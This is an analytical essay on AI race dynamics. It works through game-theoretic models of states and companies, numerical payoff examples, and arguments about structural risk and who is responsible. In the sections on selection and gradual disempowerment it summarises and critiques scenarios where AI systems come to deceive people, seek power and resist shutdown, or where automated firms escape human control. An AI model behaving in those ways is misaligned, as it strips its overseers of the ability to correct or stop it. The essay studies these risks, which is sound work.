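Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the second team is close behind. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy in the third row but safer in the fourth, where enmity is lower.

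Extra teams can occasionally lower the risk. When *e* is 0.5, *µ* is 4 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

### What a team could be

Armstrong and colleagues did not specify whether a team was a company or a country. They suggested lowering enmity by building trust "between nations and groups", and lowering the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge.

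The risk in the model depends on whether the teams are companies or countries. Suppose that three American companies and two Chinese ones are in the race, that *µ* and *e* are 1, and that nobody knows any capabilities. If the teams are companies, there are five of them and the risk is 80 percent. If the teams are countries, there are two and the risk is 50 percent. A merger between two of the American companies would lower the risk to 75 percent if the teams are companies, but wouldn't change it if they are countries. Anyone who uses this model to recommend mergers therefore has to show that companies choose how much safety to have.

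Enmity also means different things at different levels. If a company will go bankrupt when a competitor wins, the company itself has as much to lose from that competitor's success as from a disaster, so its *e* is close to 1, even if its managers are on excellent terms with the competitor's. But the managers and shareholders would survive a bankruptcy and might not survive a disaster, so their personal *e* is much lower. Which figure to use depends on whether the company acts for its own survival or for theirs. A state's enmity depends on who its rival is and what that rival would do if it won.

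The assumption that one team wins everything is more natural for states that fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It fits companies less well, because in most markets the company in second place still has customers. The assumption of fixed capabilities also suits states better, because a country's economy and scientific workforce change slowly, while a start-up can raise billions of dollars in one funding round or lose its best researchers to a competitor.

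It is easier to change how much rivals know about each other when they are companies than when they are governments. A government can order companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do, but nobody can order two governments to do this, so they have to rely on spies, voluntary disclosure or an agreement on inspections.

### States with luck and different regimes

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, built on this model and made the players two states competing for a dangerous military technology. They also described the teams in the earlier work as states when they summarized it. They assumed that a state's capability depends on things such as its GDP or military spending, and treated it as fixed, arguing that these races are generally too short for a state to raise its military budget by much. That argument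 would apply to few AI companies.

Their main addition was luck. In the original model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave state *i*, with a score of *k*ᵢ, the following chance of beating state *j*:

exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)]

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5, and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 20. Economists commonly use such functions to model competition between firms to innovate. Applying one to states seems legitimate, because the formula describes how uncertain research is, which need not depend on whether a company or a defense ministry funds the research.

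More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race was safer when states knew each other's capabilities than when they knew only their own, as long as decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6. Above that, openness was more dangerous. Learning each other's capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart but much harder if they are close.

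They gave a historical example of each. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. A credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, publicly revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite program.

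In the missile example, what the United States "knew" was an estimate from the Air Force, which had an interest in building missiles. Allison's second and third models would start with the Air Force and that interest, whereas a model with two states includes only one American belief.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let one internal feature of states vary. They suggested that autocracies may care less than democracies about avoiding a disaster, and found that a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Enmity also varies with the rival. They presumed that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Nazi Germany.

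*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds time to a race between two states. Each can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it has learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. Keeping a rival just behind can therefore be more dangerous than letting it catch up. To apply this to US policy on China, one would need to know how hostile the two governments are and how far apart they are in the race. One could not infer the governments' hostility from the hostility between two companies' chief executives.

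### When would a state prefer a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each state would gain by continuing, whatever its rival did. The paper works out how bad a catastrophe would have to be to make that claim false.

The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be much larger than anything they stand to win. Finally, *σ* is the uncertainty about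 whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

When the two states are equally capable, there are two thresholds. A state prefers to pause, provided that its rival pauses, if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*)) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1

It prefers to pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1

Here *s* is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the advantage in speed that a racing state has over a pausing one. These are the thresholds for three sets of values that the paper uses:

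| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. If the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater, pausing becomes attractive even when a catastrophe would be less bad.

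A gap in capability can lead the frontrunner to pause while the laggard races. With the values in the first row and a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. The laggard races alone if *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

These results depend on *C*, and it's hard to say what *C* is for a state. As evidence that it is rising, the paper cites an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of several AI companies, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Roussel and colleagues accept that these opinions, which are all those of individuals, need not change policy. They add evidence about governments, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of national AI safety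 institutes. This evidence is at the level of the state, but government policies can be reversed quickly, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American value of *C* may therefore depend on who won the last election, and Roussel and colleagues list the election cycle among the things their model leaves out.

The same passage contains a clearer slip. The open letter warned that competition was driving labs to cut corners on safety, and the paper describes this as its Preemption world, in which both players race. But the players in that world are states, and labs could be cutting corners to beat one another even if neither government was trying to race.

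The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also moves from companies to countries, but it states the assumption that links them, so readers can examine it. The report opens with technology companies racing, and mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. It then models two countries, on the assumption that countries guide their firms' choices.

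In that model, the first country to build artificial general intelligence gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the careful one has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise a coordination game, in which both can safely hold back if each expects the other to. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then gains a country 2, so any shared cost above 2 ends the prisoner's dilemma.

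Other work on states also finds room for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race as a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the geopolitical race to include cumulative existential risks, which could create conditions for cooperation.

### Models with companies as players

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g* < 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows in proportion to exp(*αA* − *βA′*), where *A* is its own capability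 and *A′* is its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

The danger enters the results as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does. There are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Pacing here means keeping level with safety research.
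- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. A firm can therefore have a selfish reason to slow down, since a disaster would end its profits too. These results are for firms that respond only to the current state of the race, and some details change if firms can respond to its whole history.

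Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. A firm that accelerates in secret builds a lead before its competitor can respond, and keeps it afterward. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

In a footnote, they write that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition." Whether they do depends on what the profit function would mean for a government. If a government mainly wants power over its rival, it gains almost nothing when both advance equally, so *β* is close to *α*. The lower dividing line then falls toward zero, and the two countries could sustain pacing even when the hazard was small. Fiercer rivalry could thus make restraint easier to sustain, because two rivals who care only about their relative position lose very little by slowing down together. The upper line stays where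 it was, so they could also get stuck in a race. To sustain pacing, they would still have to see each other's progress in time to respond, which is probably harder for governments than for two companies in the same city.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about states by giving them a different payoff. Each country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff leaves out disaster because the model assumes that states in a geopolitical contest value relative capability over absolute safety. The paper makes the change of payoff explicit when it changes the player, but its conclusion depends on how good the evidence is that governments think this way.

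In some models of companies, a disaster harms only the company that cut corners. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. A company that has cut corners may lose everything it earned, but its competitor keeps its own earnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives thresholds for a game of this kind in which each company always develops safely or always unsafely. If constant corner-cutting carries less than about a 51.5 percent chance of losing everything, the only equilibrium is for both to cut corners. Between that and about 92.1 percent there are two equilibria, and above that both develop safely. This is a reasonable model of a company that risks a ruinous lawsuit, but it doesn't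 fit extinction, where one company's carelessness also kills its competitors' staff and customers.

### A worked example with two countries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gave a numerical example in March 2026. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if only its rival does, and 10 percent if neither does.

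Carlsmith did not assign values to the outcomes, so the following numbers are only illustrations. Say that extinction is worth 0 to the country, a world order led by itself 1, one led by its rival 0.5, and one that they share 0.75. If both rush, assume a 55 percent risk of extinction and even odds of winning. The country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slow | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
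| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 0.34 |

The country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival goes slow or rushes. When the rival's payoffs are similar, this is a stag hunt. Going slow is the better bet if the country thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

The game changes if these values change. If the shared order is worth less than about 0.56, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 0.38, the country would even prefer that both rush. Rushing also becomes dominant if the risk when both go slow rises from 10 percent to more than a third. But if the risk when both rush is above about 73 percent, the country should go slow even if its rival doesn't. Carlsmith also mentions this last possibility, since two hasty projects may fail in different ways.

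He also warns that the players may have false beliefs or destructive values. A leader who thinks superintelligence carries no risk of extinction would expect a payoff of 1 from rushing alone and 0.75 from mutual restraint, and so would rush. One such leader is enough to prevent cooperation, even if the stag hunt correctly describes both countries' interests. The numbers in the table are therefore claims about what the people who control a government believe and want.

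A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a threshold that needs fewer numbers. If nothing happens when nobody builds superintelligence, and if building it ends either in winning or in doom, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

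The algebra applies to any two players, and the post says that the rival could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. It then applies the threshold to the estimates of AI company heads, two of whom have put the risk at 10 percent or more, and concludes that "by lab CEOs' own lights" cooperation with China should be possible. But chief executives don't sign treaties with China, so their estimates show only whether they should want one. To show that the US government is in a stag hunt, one would need the estimates of the president and the president's advisers, or a reason to think that they defer to the chief executives. The post also mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss of control over AI. This is evidence about the right kind of actor, though the post's author wasn't sure what to make of it.

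### A worked example with five companies

Now take five companies in one country. These numbers are illustrations too. There is a 10 percent risk of a disaster that kills everyone even if all five companies stop, and each company that races adds 10 percentage points. Survival is worth 1 to a company that has stopped and 1.5 to one that has raced, because racing brings in extra profit. The payoffs to one company are:

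| Other companies racing | If it stops | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 |

Racing gives a company a higher payoff in every row, so all five companies race, the risk of disaster reaches 60 percent, and each company gets 0.6. If all five had stopped, each would have gotten 0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. Trust wouldn't solve it, since a company that was certain the other four would stop could still raise its payoff from 0.9 to 1.2 by racing.

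The result depends on how profitable racing is. If survival were worth less than 1.125 to a company that raced, each company would stop racing regardless of what the others did. Above 1.25, racing is always better. The example also ignores the customers a company might lose by stopping, and counting that loss would make racing more attractive.

A government that can bind all five companies chooses how many of them race, while each company chooses only whether to race itself, given what the other four do. If the government cares only about survival, it compares a 90 percent chance if none race with a 40 percent chance if all do. Even if it counts every company's profits in full, the five payoffs add up to 4.5 when none race, 3 when all do, and less than 4.5 for any number in between. The government can therefore prefer to stop them all for the same reasons that each company wants the others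 to stop. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements partly because governments exist to solve coordination problems of this kind.

The two examples can describe the same world, with companies in a prisoner's dilemma inside countries that are in a stag hunt. "Go slow" is then an option for a country only if its government can make its companies slow down. If it can't, the companies will keep racing even when both governments trust each other completely, and the countries can't get the payoff of 0.675 in the two-country table.

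## If competition produces a catastrophe, is anyone choosing it?

In a game-theoretic model, a disaster follows from moves that the players choose. Several writers on AI describe competition in a way that seems to leave out choice. They think it could end in a catastrophe that nobody wants, and that replacing any one leader or company would barely change the odds. Readers sometimes go further and conclude that no one in the race could act differently, because the system drives it. This argument moves from a premise about the system to a conclusion about people, companies and governments, so it needs another premise to connect them.

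### Traps, structures and processes

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, asked how a system can survive when everyone in it hates it. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg that blames the god Moloch for the evils of civilization. Alexander's less supernatural answer is a trap with four steps:

1. Several actors compete for one thing, such as profit, food or military strength.
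2. One of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value.
3. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose.
4. Once they all have, each is about as competitive as before, and what they gave up is gone.

The essay's examples work in two different ways. In one example, rats multiply on an island until food runs short. Rats that stop making art and spend all their time looking for food leave more offspring, and after some generations no rat makes art. This trap works by selection, because the artistic rats die out. In the other example, a country's rules require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to punish disobedience. Everyone hates the rules but obeys them. Unlike the artistic rats, the citizens survive, and they could stop tomorrow if they all expected one another to.

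*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can win if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. The argument is more convincing for the citizens than for the rats. A few citizens willing to ignore violations could weaken the rules, but selection works against even a rat that spends only 5 percent of its time on art.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought a similar explanation into AI policy. People usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, which directs attention to a careless engineer or a malicious user at the end of the causal chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives of the people around it. They argued that in many situations the level of risk would "basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. Similarly, it may be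 more useful to ask what made a slope so steep than what set off the avalanche.

One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive one. If AI helps rivals find its hidden submarines and mobile missiles, the state may fear losing its weapons before it can use them. In a crisis, this gives even a purely defensive government a reason to escalate first. A resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

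Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, emphasized how persistent such situations can be. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about processes that continue regardless of which agent carries out which step. ("Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors.) A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday case. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Critch's main story about AI, the Production Web, goes like this:

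1. Technology companies sell software that automates management. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it.
2. Automated firms in construction, manufacturing, utilities and other industries trade with one another until they no longer need anyone else.
3. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Nobody can show harm in court, because the goods are plentiful and cheap.
4. The firms use up land, water and other things that people need to live, and by then no one can shut them down.

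Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of losing business. The ending stays the same because competition acts as a control loop, like a thermostat. Whatever slows production loses ground, no matter who is responsible. The retellings illustrate what robustness means, but they aren't evidence for it, since Critch wrote all the endings.

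Competition explains why firms in the story would automate, but not why their owners would lose control. A fully automated company could be just as productive while using its wealth as its shareholders wished. Critch attributes the loss of control to training, which he says gives the software objectives that nobody fully understands. Someone could reject this claim about how well people can control AI while accepting everything the story assumes about markets.

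### Selection and gradual disempowerment

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied competition to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits spread better than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to get better results, and other companies will copy it. After many rounds, the most common AIs may be ones that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, although nobody set out to build them.

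The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Dogs compete for human owners, and the winners are mostly friendly. As long as people choose which AIs to copy and can foresee some of the effects, selection may favor obedience. They agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) asks why Hendrycks didn't build a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists do. Such a model would have to weigh the commercial advantage of unscrupulous AIs against people's preference for obedient ones, which is where the two sides disagree.

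Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that humanity could lose control even if each AI does what its user asks. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. AI would remove that dependence:

1. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors, so less money reaches households as wages.
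2. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits. Like governments that live on oil revenue, they have less reason to listen to citizens. Automated armies and police don't refuse orders, and they make revolt harder.
3. AIs produce more of what people read and watch, and become their advisers and companions. Ideas can then spread even if they harm the people who hold them.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public, which leads to more automation.

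In the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can't command resources or influence decisions, and may not survive. They add that fixing one part of the system can weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by no single agent.

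Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the strikes, protest movements and political conflict that new technologies have often provoked. In 2023, for example, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies' influence and AI policing to overcome most resistance. The historical evidence is inconclusive. Soldiers defeated the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, but those soldiers could at least have refused to fire, which is one of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues think will disappear.

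For any of these mechanisms to run, people at several levels have to act in particular ways:

| Mechanism | Individuals | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | Put up with a system they dislike because resisting alone is costly | Give up safety or good wages to keep up | Compete too, so they fail to set common rules |
| Structural risk (nuclear case) | Leaders escalate because they fear losing their weapons | Supply better tracking technology | Use it to find rivals' submarines and missiles |
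| Production Web | Managers hand over decisions; consumers buy the cheap goods | Automate, then trade with other automated firms | Loosen rules to attract business |
| Selection among AIs | Supervisors stop checking AIs that seem reliable | Copy whichever AIs get the best results | Give AIs more authority to keep up with rivals |
| Gradual disempowerment | Accept AI advice and companionship | Replace workers and lobby against regulation | Automate their officials, police and armies |

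Every row includes many decisions, but none is a decision to cause a catastrophe. A manager who automates a department chooses to cut costs and may never think about the other consequences.

### Is the catastrophe permitted or likely?

In *Man, the State and War*, Waltz distinguished permissive causes, which allow something to happen, from immediate causes, which bring it about on a particular occasion. The absence of a world government is a permissive cause of war, since nothing reliably stops one state from attacking another. But there was no world government in peaceful decades either, so its absence can't explain why a war began in 1914 and not in 1904. Waltz looked to the acts of particular people and states to explain why particular wars began.

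Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the argument that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Although the timetables made delay frightening, Tsar Nicholas II delayed general mobilization for a day. He approved it on 29 July 1914, canceled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm, and approved it again the next day under pressure from his ministers and generals.

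A permissive cause can still make a disaster likely if there are enough potential immediate causes. Suppose each of five companies has a 5 percent chance per year of making a decision that causes a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one such decision is 23 percent in one year and 72 percent over five years. An observer could then expect a catastrophe without knowing which company would cause it. To show that a catastrophe is likely, a system-level argument needs some estimate of how often people will make such a decision and a reason why nothing would stop them.

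Competition usually encourages some actions as well as permitting them. It can reward a company for cutting corners, which makes corner-cutting more common, whereas anarchy only leaves a state free to attack. System-level arguments about AI can therefore be stronger than an appeal to anarchy alone. But the reward makes only the corner-cutting likely, and the later steps toward catastrophe need their own support.

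Judged this way, the nuclear example shows that AI could permit a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make no larger claim, and say that the example's plausibility remains to be seen. In Critch's Flash War story, two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have, and one system malfunctions. Everyone dies in both versions of the story, with and without people in the loop. That is possible, but the probability depends on how often such systems malfunction and how often people doubt them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

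The opening steps of gradual disempowerment seem likely. Companies already have reasons to automate and to oppose regulation, and states already compete in AI research. The claim that people will end up unable to feed themselves has much less support, because it requires every means of correction to fail. Hendrycks's argument that selfish AIs are likely succeeds only if selection is faster than people's deliberate choices. Alexander's traps lead reliably to the bottom when competition is intense and unlimited, but his essay lists four limits on competition: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, and is less sure about coordination.

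### Could anyone do otherwise?

"The system drives the race" might mean that everyone in the race has strong incentives to continue, or that no one could change the outcome alone. Neither implies that no one could act differently. A company with strong incentives to release a model can still delay it and accept some loss. Anyone who says the delay would make no difference already assumes that the company could delay.

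Even if no actor could change the outcome alone, several together might, and assuming otherwise is the fallacy of composition. Critch notes that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member. Singer made a related point in his 1960 review of Waltz's book, suggesting that the key variable might be how decision-makers perceive and respond to the system, rather than the system itself.

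The best reply appeals to selection. Perhaps anyone could refuse to race, but other actors would replace those who did, so the race would go on as before. This is a genuine linking premise, because it explains how the system could produce the same result whatever particular people decide. Whether it is true depends on how quickly and completely others replace those who refuse.

### How fast would replacement have to be?

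For a rough idea of the speed required, suppose that cautious and reckless companies each start with half of all AI development, and that reckless development grows relative to cautious development by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years, the cautious companies have this share of the total:

1 / (1 + *f*ᵗ)

| Reckless companies' yearly advantage | Cautious share after 5 years | Years until it falls to 10% | Years until it falls to 1% |
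|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (*f* = 1.2) | 29% | 12 | 25 |
| 50% (*f* = 1.5) | 12% | 5.4 | 11 |
| 100% (*f* = 2) | 3% | 3.2 | 6.6 |

If the dangerous period is five years away, a growth advantage of 20 percent a year for less cautious companies is far too small to drive out caution in time. Reducing the cautious companies' share to a tenth would take an advantage of about 55 percent a year. AI companies' growth rates can differ by that much, but selection works against caution only if caution is the reason for the slower growth. Caution can also help a company grow, because some customers prefer a careful supplier.

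When a company stops racing, how fully others replace it matters as much as how quickly. Suppose each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster. If one company stops and others make up a fraction *r* of what it would have added, the risk falls by 10(1 − *r*) points. Stopping leaves the risk unchanged only if *r* is exactly 1, and at 0.9 it still lowers the risk by one point. If *r* is above 1, because the replacements are more careless, stopping raises the risk. Even complete replacement may take a year or two, and safety researchers could use that time.

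Replacement also happens at very different speeds at different levels. A customer can switch to another AI model in an afternoon, and a board can dismiss a chief executive in a day. Building a new company that can train the most capable models takes years and billions of dollars. Rivals hardly ever replace a great power, and anyone using Waltz's comparison of states with firms has to allow for that. Hendrycks points out that AIs could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime, so they could evolve extremely fast. In the same paper, he predicts that companies and countries that resist automation will lose out to those that don't. The speed of AI evolution doesn't show that this will happen quickly, because a country isn't replaced every time its software is.

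*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states that selection is plausible when many developers are making many different AI systems. But the frontier has few developers, and Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by a handful of large corporations. A company that stops alone can still lose its customers immediately, because the others already have similar models. But if most of the leading companies stopped, few would be left to replace them.

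The newcomers would need chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines for making them. Chinese firms make some AI chips without those machines, though less efficiently. So the speed of replacement would depend partly on whom people at a few suppliers decided to sell to and which exports officials in a few governments decided to allow, and those people could decide otherwise.

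Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop his concept, explains that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where the roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular firms do. That is reasonable for wheat farming, but when only one company fills a role, explaining something by the role is the same as explaining it by the company.

Some facts favor the selection reply. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it caught up with the leading companies within about two years. If one company stopped, its researchers might leave to work for competitors, and it might rent its data centers to them. A single frontier company may therefore be fairly easy to replace. But replacing most of the frontier companies at once would probably take years, unless suppliers and governments wanted it to happen quickly.

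### Blaming a few leaders

The opposite error is to explain the race entirely by the vanity or greed of a few executives and presidents. Some may well be vain or greedy, but their replacements would face many of the same pressures. Alexander suggests that an absolute monarch escapes such pressures because he has already won every competition. But real monarchs depend on generals and officials who can overthrow them, so even their choices depend on other people's incentives.

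The 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian shows how character and pressure combine. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. More careful engineers might have left the brake on, but they would still have been under pressure to make the unit look successful.

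Calling a risk structural can seem to excuse everyone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, said that the word suggests no specific person or organization was in the wrong. "Accident" can leave more room for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter suggested that much of the danger from AI lies between accident and misuse, in negligence, where people cause harm they didn't intend but should have prevented. Negligence can have structural causes. If every company in an industry skips the same safety test, competition may explain why, but each company is still responsible for skipping it.

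We can estimate how much a leader's character matters by imagining a different leader under the same incentives, then the same leader under different incentives. Suppose a chief executive releases a risky model in March. If any likely successor would have released it by April, the chief executive's character explains about a month of the haste. If a successor would have waited a year for better safeguards, and the company could have survived the wait, the chief executive's judgment explains much more.

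## Who is racing: the United States and China, or their companies?

A chief executive may release a model early because a competitor is about to release a better one. A president may drop a safety rule out of fear that China will get ahead. People describe both as moves in "the AI race", but the chief executive and the president have different rivals, and a truce in one contest would not end the other.

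The phrase combines at least four claims:

| Claim | Who competes | What winning would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compete for customers and talent | AI companies, often within one country | Revenue, investors, the best researchers |
| Governments promote national industries | States, through subsidies, trade policy and lighter rules | A larger share of the world's AI business |
| Militaries adopt AI | Armed forces and their suppliers | Better weapons and intelligence |
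| Governments strive to reach superintelligence first | States | A decisive strategic advantage |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, the German and Japanese governments have both supported their carmakers for decades, but neither thought that selling more cars would let it rule the other.

People in the field have drawn such distinctions for years. In *AGI*, slides for a talk on racing and cooperating, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed national strategies, research talent, business and military applications as separate contests. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

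### Companies and national industries

American AI companies compete with one another. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe labs that change places on the leaderboards every month. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

Chinese companies compete too, with less money. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation by Transformer, Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Even so, JPMorgan analysts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’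 is not real conflict* (2026) wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close to the best American models while being free to download and much cheaper to run.

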